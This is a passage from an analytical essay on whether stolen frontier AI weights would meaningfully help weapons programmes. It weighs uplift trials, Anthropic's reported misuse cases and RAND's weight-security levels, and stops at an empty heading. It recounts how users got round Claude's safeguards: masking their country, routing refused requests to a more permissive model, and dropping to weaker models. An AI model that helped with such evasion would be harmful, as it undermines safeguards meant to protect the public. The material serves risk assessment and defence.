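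Outsiders take part in much of the testing, but running a test is different from checking the company's overall conclusion. Deloitte ran one of the expert panels for Mythos 5, and Frontier Design ran the crop exercises. Help Net Security lists Frontier Design, UK AISI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, among the organisations that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

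In September 2026, outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2. Their main objection was that this conclusion rested on the subjective opinions of a few people, perhaps fewer than ten. They also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders access to the model to assess other dangers.

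The reviewers suspected that one of the computer-based tests underestimated the model. Its human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. This objection is serious in the case of theft because a thief could exceed the company's budget. A server running at a tenth of the speed Nvidia advertised for DeepSeek-R1 would produce a million tokens in about 45 minutes. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 more time, twice as many tokens and a set of earlier attempts to learn from, the results improved on most measures.

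Other problems with the tests could make a stolen model look weaker than it is. The versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 without refusal training still refused a small share of biology tasks or did them badly, though Anthropic thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Many participants also had only a day or two with the model, while a real team could spend months learning to use it well.

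There are also reasons to expect less from a stolen model. Anthropic suspects that overconfidence and poor judgement may be worse in the versions without refusal training than in the finished model. If that also holds for a stolen model after someone has removed its refusals, its advice would be somewhat less reliable than what the company's customers get. The crop exercises paired each biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and a small team might not have such a person. Anthropic also notes that AI systems generally do less well in real work than on well-defined tests.

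### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is less public evidence on chemistry than on biology, but some of it suggests that models help more in chemistry. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that chemical weapons specialists rated the help from Mythos 5 at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating from biologists. The company also ran a trial with ten chemists who had doctorates but were not weapons experts, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported that those with the model did significantly better, though a comparison group of three is very small. The model group's plans looked plausible on paper but still depended on solving technical problems that the model could not.

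Carrying out some of the model's advice would also have required trained chemists. That would stop many novices but hinder a team of specialists much less.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published ratings from only three chemistry experts. Two gave the model a 3 on the company's scale, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it a 0. The median is 3 ("like a specialist") and the average is 2 ("saves time"), so the verdict depends on which is used. The scores can't show whether the expert who gave the 0 asked harder questions, used the model badly or had higher standards.

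Almost nothing is public about how much models help experts with nuclear weapons. The section on radiological and nuclear risks in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 was less than a page long, while the biology results filled about ten pages. The company's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, but the results are not public.

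This secrecy is reasonable because grading a model's answers about weapon design reveals which ones are right. Much of that information is classified in the United States, even if a person or machine works it out independently. Outsiders therefore can't compare the help a physicist gets from a 2026 model with what Dobson and Selden managed in the 1960s with a library and a computer.

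## What do detected cases of scientists and weapons engineers using AI show?

A provider can watch people use its model in their real work for weeks, whereas trials give volunteers an artificial task. The most detailed public account of such use is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Two parts concern people with the sort of expertise the stolen-model scenario assumes: working biologists, and engineers developing conventional weapons such as rockets and drones.

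The people in these cases all used hosted models with Anthropic's safeguards in place, and none had stolen weights. Only one instance of misuse, a distillation campaign, involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, which a thief would presumably want most. The cases are therefore better evidence of who wants this kind of help and what they do with it than of how much a stolen model could help them.

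### Five biology cases

The five biology cases involve scientists who bypassed the controls meant to stop people in certain countries from using Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Project | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research planned at a military institute | Blocked the request for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
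| Study of how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Study planning, data analysis and editing |
| Study of how a virus evades the immune system | Did not block the work | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Research on animal venoms | Let most of the work through | A database, and software for designing new molecules |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Let most of the work through | Computational design and progress reports |

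Anthropic noticed the military institute in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments could have made a naturally occurring virus more dangerous, although similar research can lead to vaccines. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Its developer had set it up so that a competitor's more permissive model handled requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the virus research continued.

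The researcher studying the animal virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a more capable model would have given. The researcher's group had a laboratory and probably had samples of the virus.

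This researcher would not have been moved to weaker models when using a stolen frontier model, so the limited help in this case is a poor guide to what the same person could get from one. The thousands of messages suggest that a working scientist found even the weak models worth using, which is some evidence of demand. However, a model can be very useful for writing up a study without bringing anyone closer to a weapon.

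The clearest example of speed is the grant application, which the user had Claude Opus 5 draft in full in an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The filter did not intervene because the project's stated aim was to weaken the virus. However, the application was only a written plan, like the protocols in the expert trials.

In the venom and toxin cases, the filter worked as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were specialists working on new molecules with possible medical uses. A hosted model was already giving them most of the help they asked for. Stealing a model would have given them privacy and perhaps more capability, but few answers that the safeguards had blocked. Anthropic has since put stricter limits on biology in its newer models,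 so a theft would help such users more now.

### Were these weapons programmes?

Anthropic says of the five that it does "not assert that they intended harm", and that it cannot reliably identify a user's purpose in highly technical work of this kind. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the virus research planned at the military institute: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

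Some reactions went beyond the evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that it contained chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described about 35 research efforts found in 30 days as potentially concerning. Anthropic had found these efforts by searching activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, and it described most of them as ordinary civilian science. It said some had notable potential for misuse but did not say how many.

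Several scientists thought Anthropic had overdramatized the cases or read too much into them. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article, relays comments they made to the journal Science. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, said a scientist in a country without access to Claude may well disguise their location simply to use a helpful tool. Military bodies in many countries also fund research on infectious disease, partly to protect their own personnel.

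Koblentz's point can be put as a formula for updating a suspicion:

odds of weapons work after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if weapons work) ÷ P(evidence if civilian work)

Suppose one project in 1,000 at such institutions is weapons work (an invented figure). Anyone using Claude from a blocked country has to get round the block, so this doesn't distinguish weapons projects from civilian ones, and the odds of weapons work stay at 1 to 999. The scientist redesigning toxins also told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports, which is more informative. If 60% of weapons projects would do that and only 10% of civilian ones, the odds become 6 to 999, or a probability of about 0.6%.

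A company might reasonably close an account at that level of suspicion, because a mistaken ban does far less damage than a missed weapons programme. It can also ban the account without establishing what the work was for, since using Claude from a blocked country already breaks its rules. The ban is therefore very weak evidence that the work was for a weapon.

Anthropic answers that even the scientists may not know whether their work is for weapons. Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This history is a good reason not to take a scientist's innocent explanation as proof. It also makes the suspicion almost impossible to disprove, since a harmless project and a well-hidden weapons project would produce the same conversations.

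### Small teams building conventional weapons

The users' purpose is much less in doubt in the conventional weapons cases. Anthropic describes six: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them, and in the other two they used it for procurement or to gather intelligence. The cases show how small technical teams divide work between themselves and a model.

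The team in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. Volz concludes from the context that the team was part of the Iran-backed Houthi movement, although Anthropic does not name the group. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers a missile and keeps it stable. They ran several copies at once, with one writing the code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

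The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic thinks the drone developers in Russia were probably freelancers who took both civilian and military jobs and had ties to a regional university. In May 2026 they began using Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones, which was meant to choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic could not confirm their claim that they had money from several Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry. Of the nine accounts linked to the group, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

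In both the Yemeni and Russian cases, the model did the work of software engineers. Anthropic says that the people in the four development cases already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. The Yemeni team had a rocket to fire, and the Russian team had the electronics. This fits the expert trials, in which a model often helped most with the parts of a project outside the user's own field.

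The comparison with biology is limited, however. A model can write finished software itself and test it on a computer within minutes, but in laboratory work it can only advise, and a person has to carry out the advice and wait for the result. Even with software, simulations did not prevent a failed launch by the Yemeni team. The team then returned to Claude, a real example of the troubleshooting that Brent and McKelvey think could replace an experienced colleague, but nobody outside the team knows whether the advice solved the problem.

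Two of the Chinese cases involved paperwork and planning as much as engineering. One user, whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer, had Claude help with a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had it critique each draft as a hostile reviewer. Another developed 12 versions of software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In the third Chinese case, the self-described leader of a three-person team used Claude to gather published information on foreign microwave weapons and their parts suppliers.

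The other Russian case involved procurement, which was often harder than design in past weapons programmes. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find foreign middlemen, draft requests for quotations in three languages and work out how to obtain European goods despite trade controls. But these were commercial goods with civilian uses, such as sensors and aircrew oxygen systems. Help with correspondence would be much less useful for obtaining fissile material from a guarded site.

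### How heavily did they use the model?

The earlier computing estimates assumed that each specialist sends 100 queries a day. The researcher with the animal virus seems to have sent a similar number. If "thousands of messages" over "several weeks" means 4,000 in four weeks, the researcher sent about 143 a day, or about 71 if the count includes Claude's replies.

The grant application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. If the account exchanged 30,000 messages in five days, it averaged 6,000 a day. At 10,000 tokens per message, that would be 60 million tokens a day, which one eight-chip server could handle if it ran reasonably efficiently. By comparison, Alibaba's distillation campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day.

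Message counts are less useful for estimating how much computing the engineers used, because their work may have been closer to the long agent runs that could strain a single server. Anthropic gives no token totals for the Yemeni or Russian groups.

### What a theft would hide

Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from the provider's records. A blocked grant application led investigators to a whole platform of researchers. Anthropic learned of the rocket's apparent failure because the team asked Claude for help with it, and read the toxin researcher's progress reports because Claude had helped write them.

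Anthropic says it also saw requests from some users of other companies' models, because Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and the requests exposed live passwords or similar credentials for a government database.

A team running stolen weights on its own machines would leave the developer with none of these records. Governments would have to rely on their earlier method, which Anthropic describes as piecing programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources. That can work for missiles, because a launch is hard to hide and somebody may find the debris. A small biology laboratory produces fewer signs, so losing the developer's records would matter more there.

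Two of the weapons teams had already reduced their dependence on Claude. The Yemeni team had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude or commercial engineering software. After Anthropic's ban, the team could no longer use Claude to write code, but it still had those tools. The researcher working on air defences ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude and connected that model to the targeting software.

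That internal model is the report's closest parallel to a stolen model, because a weapons researcher was using it outside any outside provider's control. The researcher also kept using Claude, perhaps because it was more capable. If so, a stolen frontier model would have been an attractive replacement for both. But the researcher may have used the internal model only for data too sensitive to send abroad, in which case we can't infer demand for a better model from its quality.

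### How representative are the cases?

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and says they are the most notable and novel examples of misuse it has found rather than typical ones. This selection makes weapons-related use look more common than it is. But Anthropic can only publish cases it detects, and the most careful users are the most likely to escape detection. Nobody can therefore work out from these cases how many such teams exist.

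The seven categories of misuse in the report do not include chemical or nuclear weapons. Specialists in those fields may not have tried to use Claude for weapons work, or may have tried without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic may also have found cases it cannot discuss, as the secrecy around its nuclear testing suggests.

Outsiders cannot check much of what Anthropic reports either. Withholding names protects scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents other experts from looking up and judging their published work. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication and found it alarming, but reading a company's account is a weaker check than reading the conversations behind it. Anthropic cites a separate Microsoft publication on the hackers' methods for one of the report's espionage cases,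 but nothing comparable for the biology cases or the weapons teams.

The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which is how it already sells its Mythos models. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, wants companies to keep publishing real incidents. But she warned, according to Dnews, that people may be overestimating how much current models can help someone who wants to misuse biology.

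Anthropic's records should be good evidence of what people asked, how often they asked it and which model answered. They are much weaker evidence of how far the answers advanced the work, because Anthropic could not see what the same people would have achieved without Claude and rarely learned what happened after a conversation ended.

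## Who would gain, and does the gain matter strategically?

Anthropic's cases show that trained people want a model's help with sensitive work. They do not show whether a small team with a stolen model would be a problem for other countries. The argument that it would be has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Consulting a model takes only a few chips.
2. A serious holder can get that many.
3. The advice makes a weapons effort likelier to succeed, faster or more harmful.
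4. Such a change matters to other states.
5. The theft of a frontier model therefore matters however few chips the holder has.

The earlier computing estimates largely support the first two claims, although a very large model could need dozens of chips, which is easy for a government but difficult for a small cell. The remaining claims are disputed. Even slightly useful advice improves a weapons effort a little, but other governments will care only if the improvement is large enough, so the argument fails if the advice falls short of that. The argument also ignores the advice the holder could have got without the theft.

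### How much does better advice change the odds?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The simplest version has two:

P(success) = P(enough knowledge) × P(materials and execution, given enough knowledge)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has a 0.5 chance of knowing enough and a 0.05 chance of then getting the materials and carrying out the work. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If a model raises the chance of knowing enough to 0.9, the chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

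The model nearly doubles the team's chance of success, but the team still fails more than 95% of the time. Even perfect knowledge would raise the chance of success only to 5%, because the team would still have to do the physical work.

Specialists also start with more knowledge. If a free open-weight model had already brought their knowledge to 0.85, replacing it with the stolen one would raise the chance of success from 0.0425 to 0.045, a quarter of a percentage point.

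Multiplying the two numbers like this assumes that advice has no effect on execution. That could be wrong in either direction. If the model also helps the team work out why its experiments fail, the chance of execution might double to 0.10, and the overall chance would be 0.09. On the other hand, the teams that know enough without AI are probably the better funded and organised ones. Teams that get there only because of the model may be worse at everything else. If half of all teams know enough unaided and the model adds another 40%, whose chance of execution is only 0.01, the average chance of success becomes:

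0.5 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.029

The same improvement in knowledge could therefore mean anything from 2.9% to 9%, depending mostly on whether a model can supply tacit knowledge. No published trial has tested this with experts in a laboratory.

Small gains also compound quickly over a longer chain. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) used accuracy scores from OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, in which people planned five stages of a biological threat, as the probabilities of success at each stage. Walsh multiplied these probabilities in 10,000 simulated runs and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The average number of deaths per attempt was 500 without the model and 1,700 with it, which corresponds to a rise in the chance of success from 0.5% to 1.7%. An improvement of about 28% at each of the five stages is enough to produce that rise.

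Those figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The differences in OpenAI's trial could have been due to chance, and a plan that earns six marks out of ten does not have a 60% chance of working. Walsh calls the scenarios theoretical and warns that the probability of an attack and its consequences depend on each other. For example, a more harmful weapon may be harder to obtain and may provoke a stronger public health response.

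The chance that at least one team succeeds also depends on how many try. If ten teams try independently, that chance is about 22% without the model (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and about 37% with it (1 − 0.955¹⁰). If only five teams would have tried without the model, the chance without it falls to 12%, and the model's effect looks much larger. However, teams that consult copies of the same model may get the same bad advice and fail together, so their attempts are not really independent.

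The scale of harm matters even more. Raising the chance of success by two percentage points adds two expected deaths per attempt if a successful attack kills 100 people, and 2,000 if it kills 100,000.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson examine whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones are the greater danger. They assume that powerful actors are rare and that an actor's chance of completing a step in an attack rises slowly with its power, then steeply, and then levels off. Under these assumptions, they find that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

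Technology that lets weak groups skip steps is much more disruptive than technology that gives everyone better advice on the same steps. In an invented example, 1,000 weak groups each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong groups each have an 80% chance. With five steps, the weak groups together can expect 0.01 successes and the strong ones 3.3. With two steps, the weak groups can expect 10 and the strong ones 6.4. In 2024 Walsh thought that AI could not yet reliably replace a step. A team with a stolen language model would still have to do the physical steps itself.

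Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in producing a biological weapon with global consequences is so much harder than the others that only a well-resourced group could do it. Montague also thinks that AI does not make this step easier. The argument is theoretical and concerns only the most extreme weapons, which a group that wanted to kill hundreds of people would not need.

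### What does a stolen model add to the alternatives?

A team that wants expert help could hire human consultants. Unlike a model, they can demonstrate a technique, and Libya bought much of its nuclear expertise from the Khan network. But consultants are scarce and expensive, and they may refuse, leave or tell the authorities. A hosted model is cheap and always available, but its provider may monitor how the team uses it.

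An open-weight model is as private to use as a stolen one, so the main advantage of stealing a model is its capability lead over the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On the index it used, which combines many tests of general ability, the average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI models released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and estimated in June that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

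Other estimates of the lag are longer. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, puts it at six and a half months for the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate, published in October, of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking.

The measured lag depends heavily on the type of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The likely reason is that developers of open models, deliberately or not, train on public questions or very similar ones. According to the analysis, the gap may be wider still in real work, but some outside companies run open models badly, which would make the measured gap too large.

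None of these estimates measures weapons-related science. The private tests are probably the better guide for difficult technical advice, so eight to ten months seems a more sensible assumption than four.

All of the estimates are also backward-looking, because they measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have reached now. A thief would want to know how long an open model will take to match the one just stolen, which nobody can measure yet. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, which suggests that the wait could be longer than these estimates.

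Stealing a model before its release would add to the thief's lead over open-weight models. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that can speed up AI research, but much less in stealing a released one if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written.

The lead also depends on how well the companies protect their hosted models. 80,000 Hours reports one estimate that Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and another that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. If American companies stopped distillation, the best free models would probably fall further behind and a stolen model would be worth more. Stronger protection of hosted models therefore makes the security of the weights more important, though this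 is hardly a reason to tolerate distillation.

### How long would the advantage last, and when would it count?

A stolen model does not improve unless its holder retrains it, while open-weight models keep getting better. A team without the stolen model could therefore wait for an equally good open-weight one and follow the same plan. It would finish later by at most the length of the wait, and by less if it used the time to gather materials or work with a weaker model. If the wait is ten months, the theft brings a three-year project forward by no more than ten months.

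For comparison, the common estimate for the Soviet atomic spies is one to two years.

The limit holds only if developers keep publishing models that are as good as the stolen one at the relevant science, and they might not. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy framework on open-weight models and biosecurity, notes that the leading Western laboratories tend to keep their best models closed, and that even Meta recently did so with its most capable one. Governments could also restrict publication, or developers could filter their training data more thoroughly. A stolen model that contains scientific knowledge missing from every freely available one could stay valuable for years.

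Even a short lead could matter to a team that is stuck on one problem, because the model has to solve it only once and the team keeps the answer after the model is out of date. Timing would also matter in a war, or to a government that expects inspectors or an attack on its facilities. But saving a few months makes little difference if something else is delaying the project, as obtaining fissile material usually does in a nuclear programme.

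A team that steals the model may gain a lead over other attackers, but it does not gain one over defenders, because the developer still has the original and may already have given governments and vetted researchers access to it. These defenders could use the same model to prepare countermeasures, although producing a vaccine or a detection system takes longer than getting advice from the model.

According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". He was talking about a race between two national industries, in which a country with many chips can use its current lead to build the next generation of models. A team that only consults a model doesn't get this compounding benefit.

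### Who would benefit most?

If Sandberg and Nelson are right that ability rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, a better adviser helps most in the middle. A very weak group still can't do the work, and a very strong one could do it already. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Holder | Ability to steal the weights | Need for the advice | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
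| **Major power with existing programmes** | High | Low in established fields | Some time saved, and perhaps help with novel weapons |
| **State seeking its first such weapons** | Moderate | High where it lacks specialists | Possibly months, if knowledge is what is holding it up |
| **Group supplied by a state** | Low without its sponsor | High | Depends on what else the sponsor provides |
| **Independent cell** | Very low | Varies with its members | Usually small, but larger if it has skilled people and a laboratory |

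#### A major power

A major power has its own laboratories, experienced staff and secret test records, and no commercial model should contain those records. Walsh cites a 2023 US State Department assessment that Russia and North Korea maintain active biological weapons programmes, and that activities in China and Iran raise concern. Better advice on making a weapon changes little for a country that already has it. The gain could be greater with novel weapons, which nobody has experience with.

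A major power also has better uses for stolen weights. Banerjee expects the greatest benefit if the model can speed up the thief's own AI research. Doing so takes a lot of chips, so a country that has them could gain far more from a theft than a few specialists would from consulting the model.

#### A state without such weapons

A state starting its first weapons programme is more worrying. It may have money, territory, legal laboratories and some good scientists, but no one who has worked on the particular problem. A model could fill some of the gaps between the scientists' specialisms, as it seemed to do for the generalists in Anthropic's crop exercises. If the state built its first weapon, neighbouring countries would have to change their defence plans, whereas a slightly better weapon in an existing arsenal might make no difference to them.

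The benefit would probably be smallest for a nuclear bomb, because the state would still need fissile material. With chemical and biological weapons, advice is more likely to be what the state is missing.

#### A group with a state behind it

The team in Yemen that used Claude to write missile software shows that an armed group can have hardware and still want technical help. A sponsor could provide that help through its own engineers, and could also supply parts or finished weapons. Sending a model instead would be cheaper and would not put the sponsor's people at risk. But the sponsor could not control what the group asked the model, or stop the group from copying it.

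A model adds little if the sponsor is already sending experts. It would matter most if the sponsor wanted to hide its help and the group already had nearly everything else it needed.

#### An independent cell

Most independent cells couldn't steal the weights or do much with the advice. A cell of trained scientists with access to a laboratory would be an exception. Aum Shinrikyo, which had both, would probably have benefited more from a good adviser than most terrorist groups would.

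### Could the weights reach weaker groups?

The organisations most able to steal a model tend to need its weapons advice least, so the danger from weaker groups depends largely on the thief selling, giving away or losing a copy.

Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts they are worth much if open-weight models are close behind. Banerjee also considers it unlikely that a state would publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically. Hackers who believe AI should be open to everyone might publish them, but Banerjee thinks such people are very unlikely to manage the theft.

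A state that wants to keep its copy secret can still lose it. Every organisation with a copy has employees who might sell it and computers that someone else might break into. If each of *k* organisations has the same chance *r* of leaking its copy in a given year, and the leaks are independent:

P(at least one leak in a year) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

If four organisations each had a 5% chance of a leak each year, which is an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19% in the first year and 34% over two years. One leak may be enough, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

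But a stolen model's advantage over free models shrinks in the time it takes to leak. If the weights reach a cell a year after the theft, and free models catch up in ten months, the cell gets nothing better than it could have downloaded. It would also need machines large enough to run the stolen model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A patient cell may find it easier to wait for one of those than to find a server for a stolen model.

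Passing the stolen model on is most dangerous when it happens quickly, when the recipient already has specialists and hardware, or when open-weight models have stopped catching up with frontier models. The first two conditions fit another government or a well-supplied group much better than an isolated cell.

### Would other states care about the change?

A state that gets its first weapon earlier than expected gives its neighbours less time to respond. Even a terrible terrorist attack usually doesn't alter the balance between states in the same way, but the reaction to it might. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation that would hold back American AI development and benefit China.

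Governments might also react to the theft itself. They could not see what the holder asks the model, so they might plan for the worst even if the advice turned out to be useless. The theft would then have a real strategic effect through fear of what the model could do.

#### The view that one success outweighs low odds

Attacks vary widely in how many people they kill, and a few extreme ones could account for most of the deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on past studies of biological and chemical terrorism, which suggest that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. If so, each tenfold increase in size adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the one before it. A long record of small attacks would then offer little reassurance, and a slight increase in the chance of a very large one would matter a great deal. The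 paper describes its extrapolation as naive, and it extends the pattern to events far larger than any known attack.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and ineffective mostly because the technology is hard, and that many groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, reports that AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Their concern is a good reason to prepare for such an attack, but it does not show how likely one is.

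Authorities may also miss the physical work. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house that police and the FBI raided in January 2026. It was linked to another laboratory found in California three years earlier, and officials had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023. The account shows that a small laboratory can escape notice for years, but not that anyone there was making a weapon.

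#### The view that the added risk is small

Sceptics answer that a lack of advice rarely stops people. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 US government analysis of open-weight models, noted that information on how to design a weapon may not be the highest barrier. Its claim that no model then available helped more than the internet is out of date, but the physical barriers to building a weapon remain.

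Terrorists also have easier options. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* expects that only a well-funded group could make a biological weapon, and asks why such a group would not choose simpler violence with roughly the same result. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology to sophisticated innovations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on extremists to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

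These are good reasons to expect little from a typical terrorist group, but the other side is worried about rare exceptions. Broekaret and Clarke, whose study of the Islamic State and AI aims for a sober assessment, still warn counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare, extreme events and open-source models. Aum wanted an apocalypse, so simpler violence would not have served its purpose. Terrorists' habits are also poor evidence of what a government seeking its first chemical or biological weapon would do.

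#### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides could accept that a model raises a team's chance of success from 2.5% to 4.5% and still disagree about how much harm a success would do and whether advice also improves the team's practical work. Anyone whose argument relies on the worst outcomes has to show that the additional teams could cause them, which Montague denies. The argument from physical barriers needs evidence that they hold when skilled people can consult a model for months, but the laboratory trials that could provide it are missing.

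The sceptics are more convincing about nuclear weapons, as long as governments keep control of fissile material, and about groups without skilled members. Concern is most justified for a state or well-funded group that has scientists and laboratories and wants biological weapons, because the material barriers are lower and the worst outcomes are worse. Even for such a group, much of the advice is available without stealing a model, and the best public estimates suggest that the extra capability would be available to everyone within about a year.

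A stolen model can matter even when the holder has few chips, because some holders could get useful advice from a single server. How much it matters depends on who has the copy, what else they have, and how far ahead of free models the copy still is. The conclusion that theft matters however few chips the holder has is therefore too broad.

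## What can reduce the danger before and after a theft?

A developer can secure a model's weights against most thieves. If the weights are stolen anyway and the developer notices, it can warn others. Governments can make the materials for a weapon harder to get, no matter which model a team uses.

### Protecting the weights

The most detailed public guide is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. It lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a company's weights. It also sorts attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

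| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

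A leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 "standard" operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially important here because the most likely thieves are states. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but within reach of the other two, so a company that is well defended against criminals may not have prepared for any of those eight.

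Each security level (SL) adds measures to the one below. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers and logs every sensitive use. At SL3, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, all copies except those serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection.

Limiting the speed helps because the files are so large:

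time to copy = size of the weights ÷ speed at which data can leave

The five-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it in about 11 hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. Limiting the connection to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the copying to 46 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The slower connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

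RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. This calculation works only if the layers are independent. An employee whose permissions open several layers has a much better chance of getting through them all.

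In 2024 the researchers thought that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts agreed on the lower levels but not on the higher ones. Their views ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would keep out anybody to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

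### How secure are the developers?

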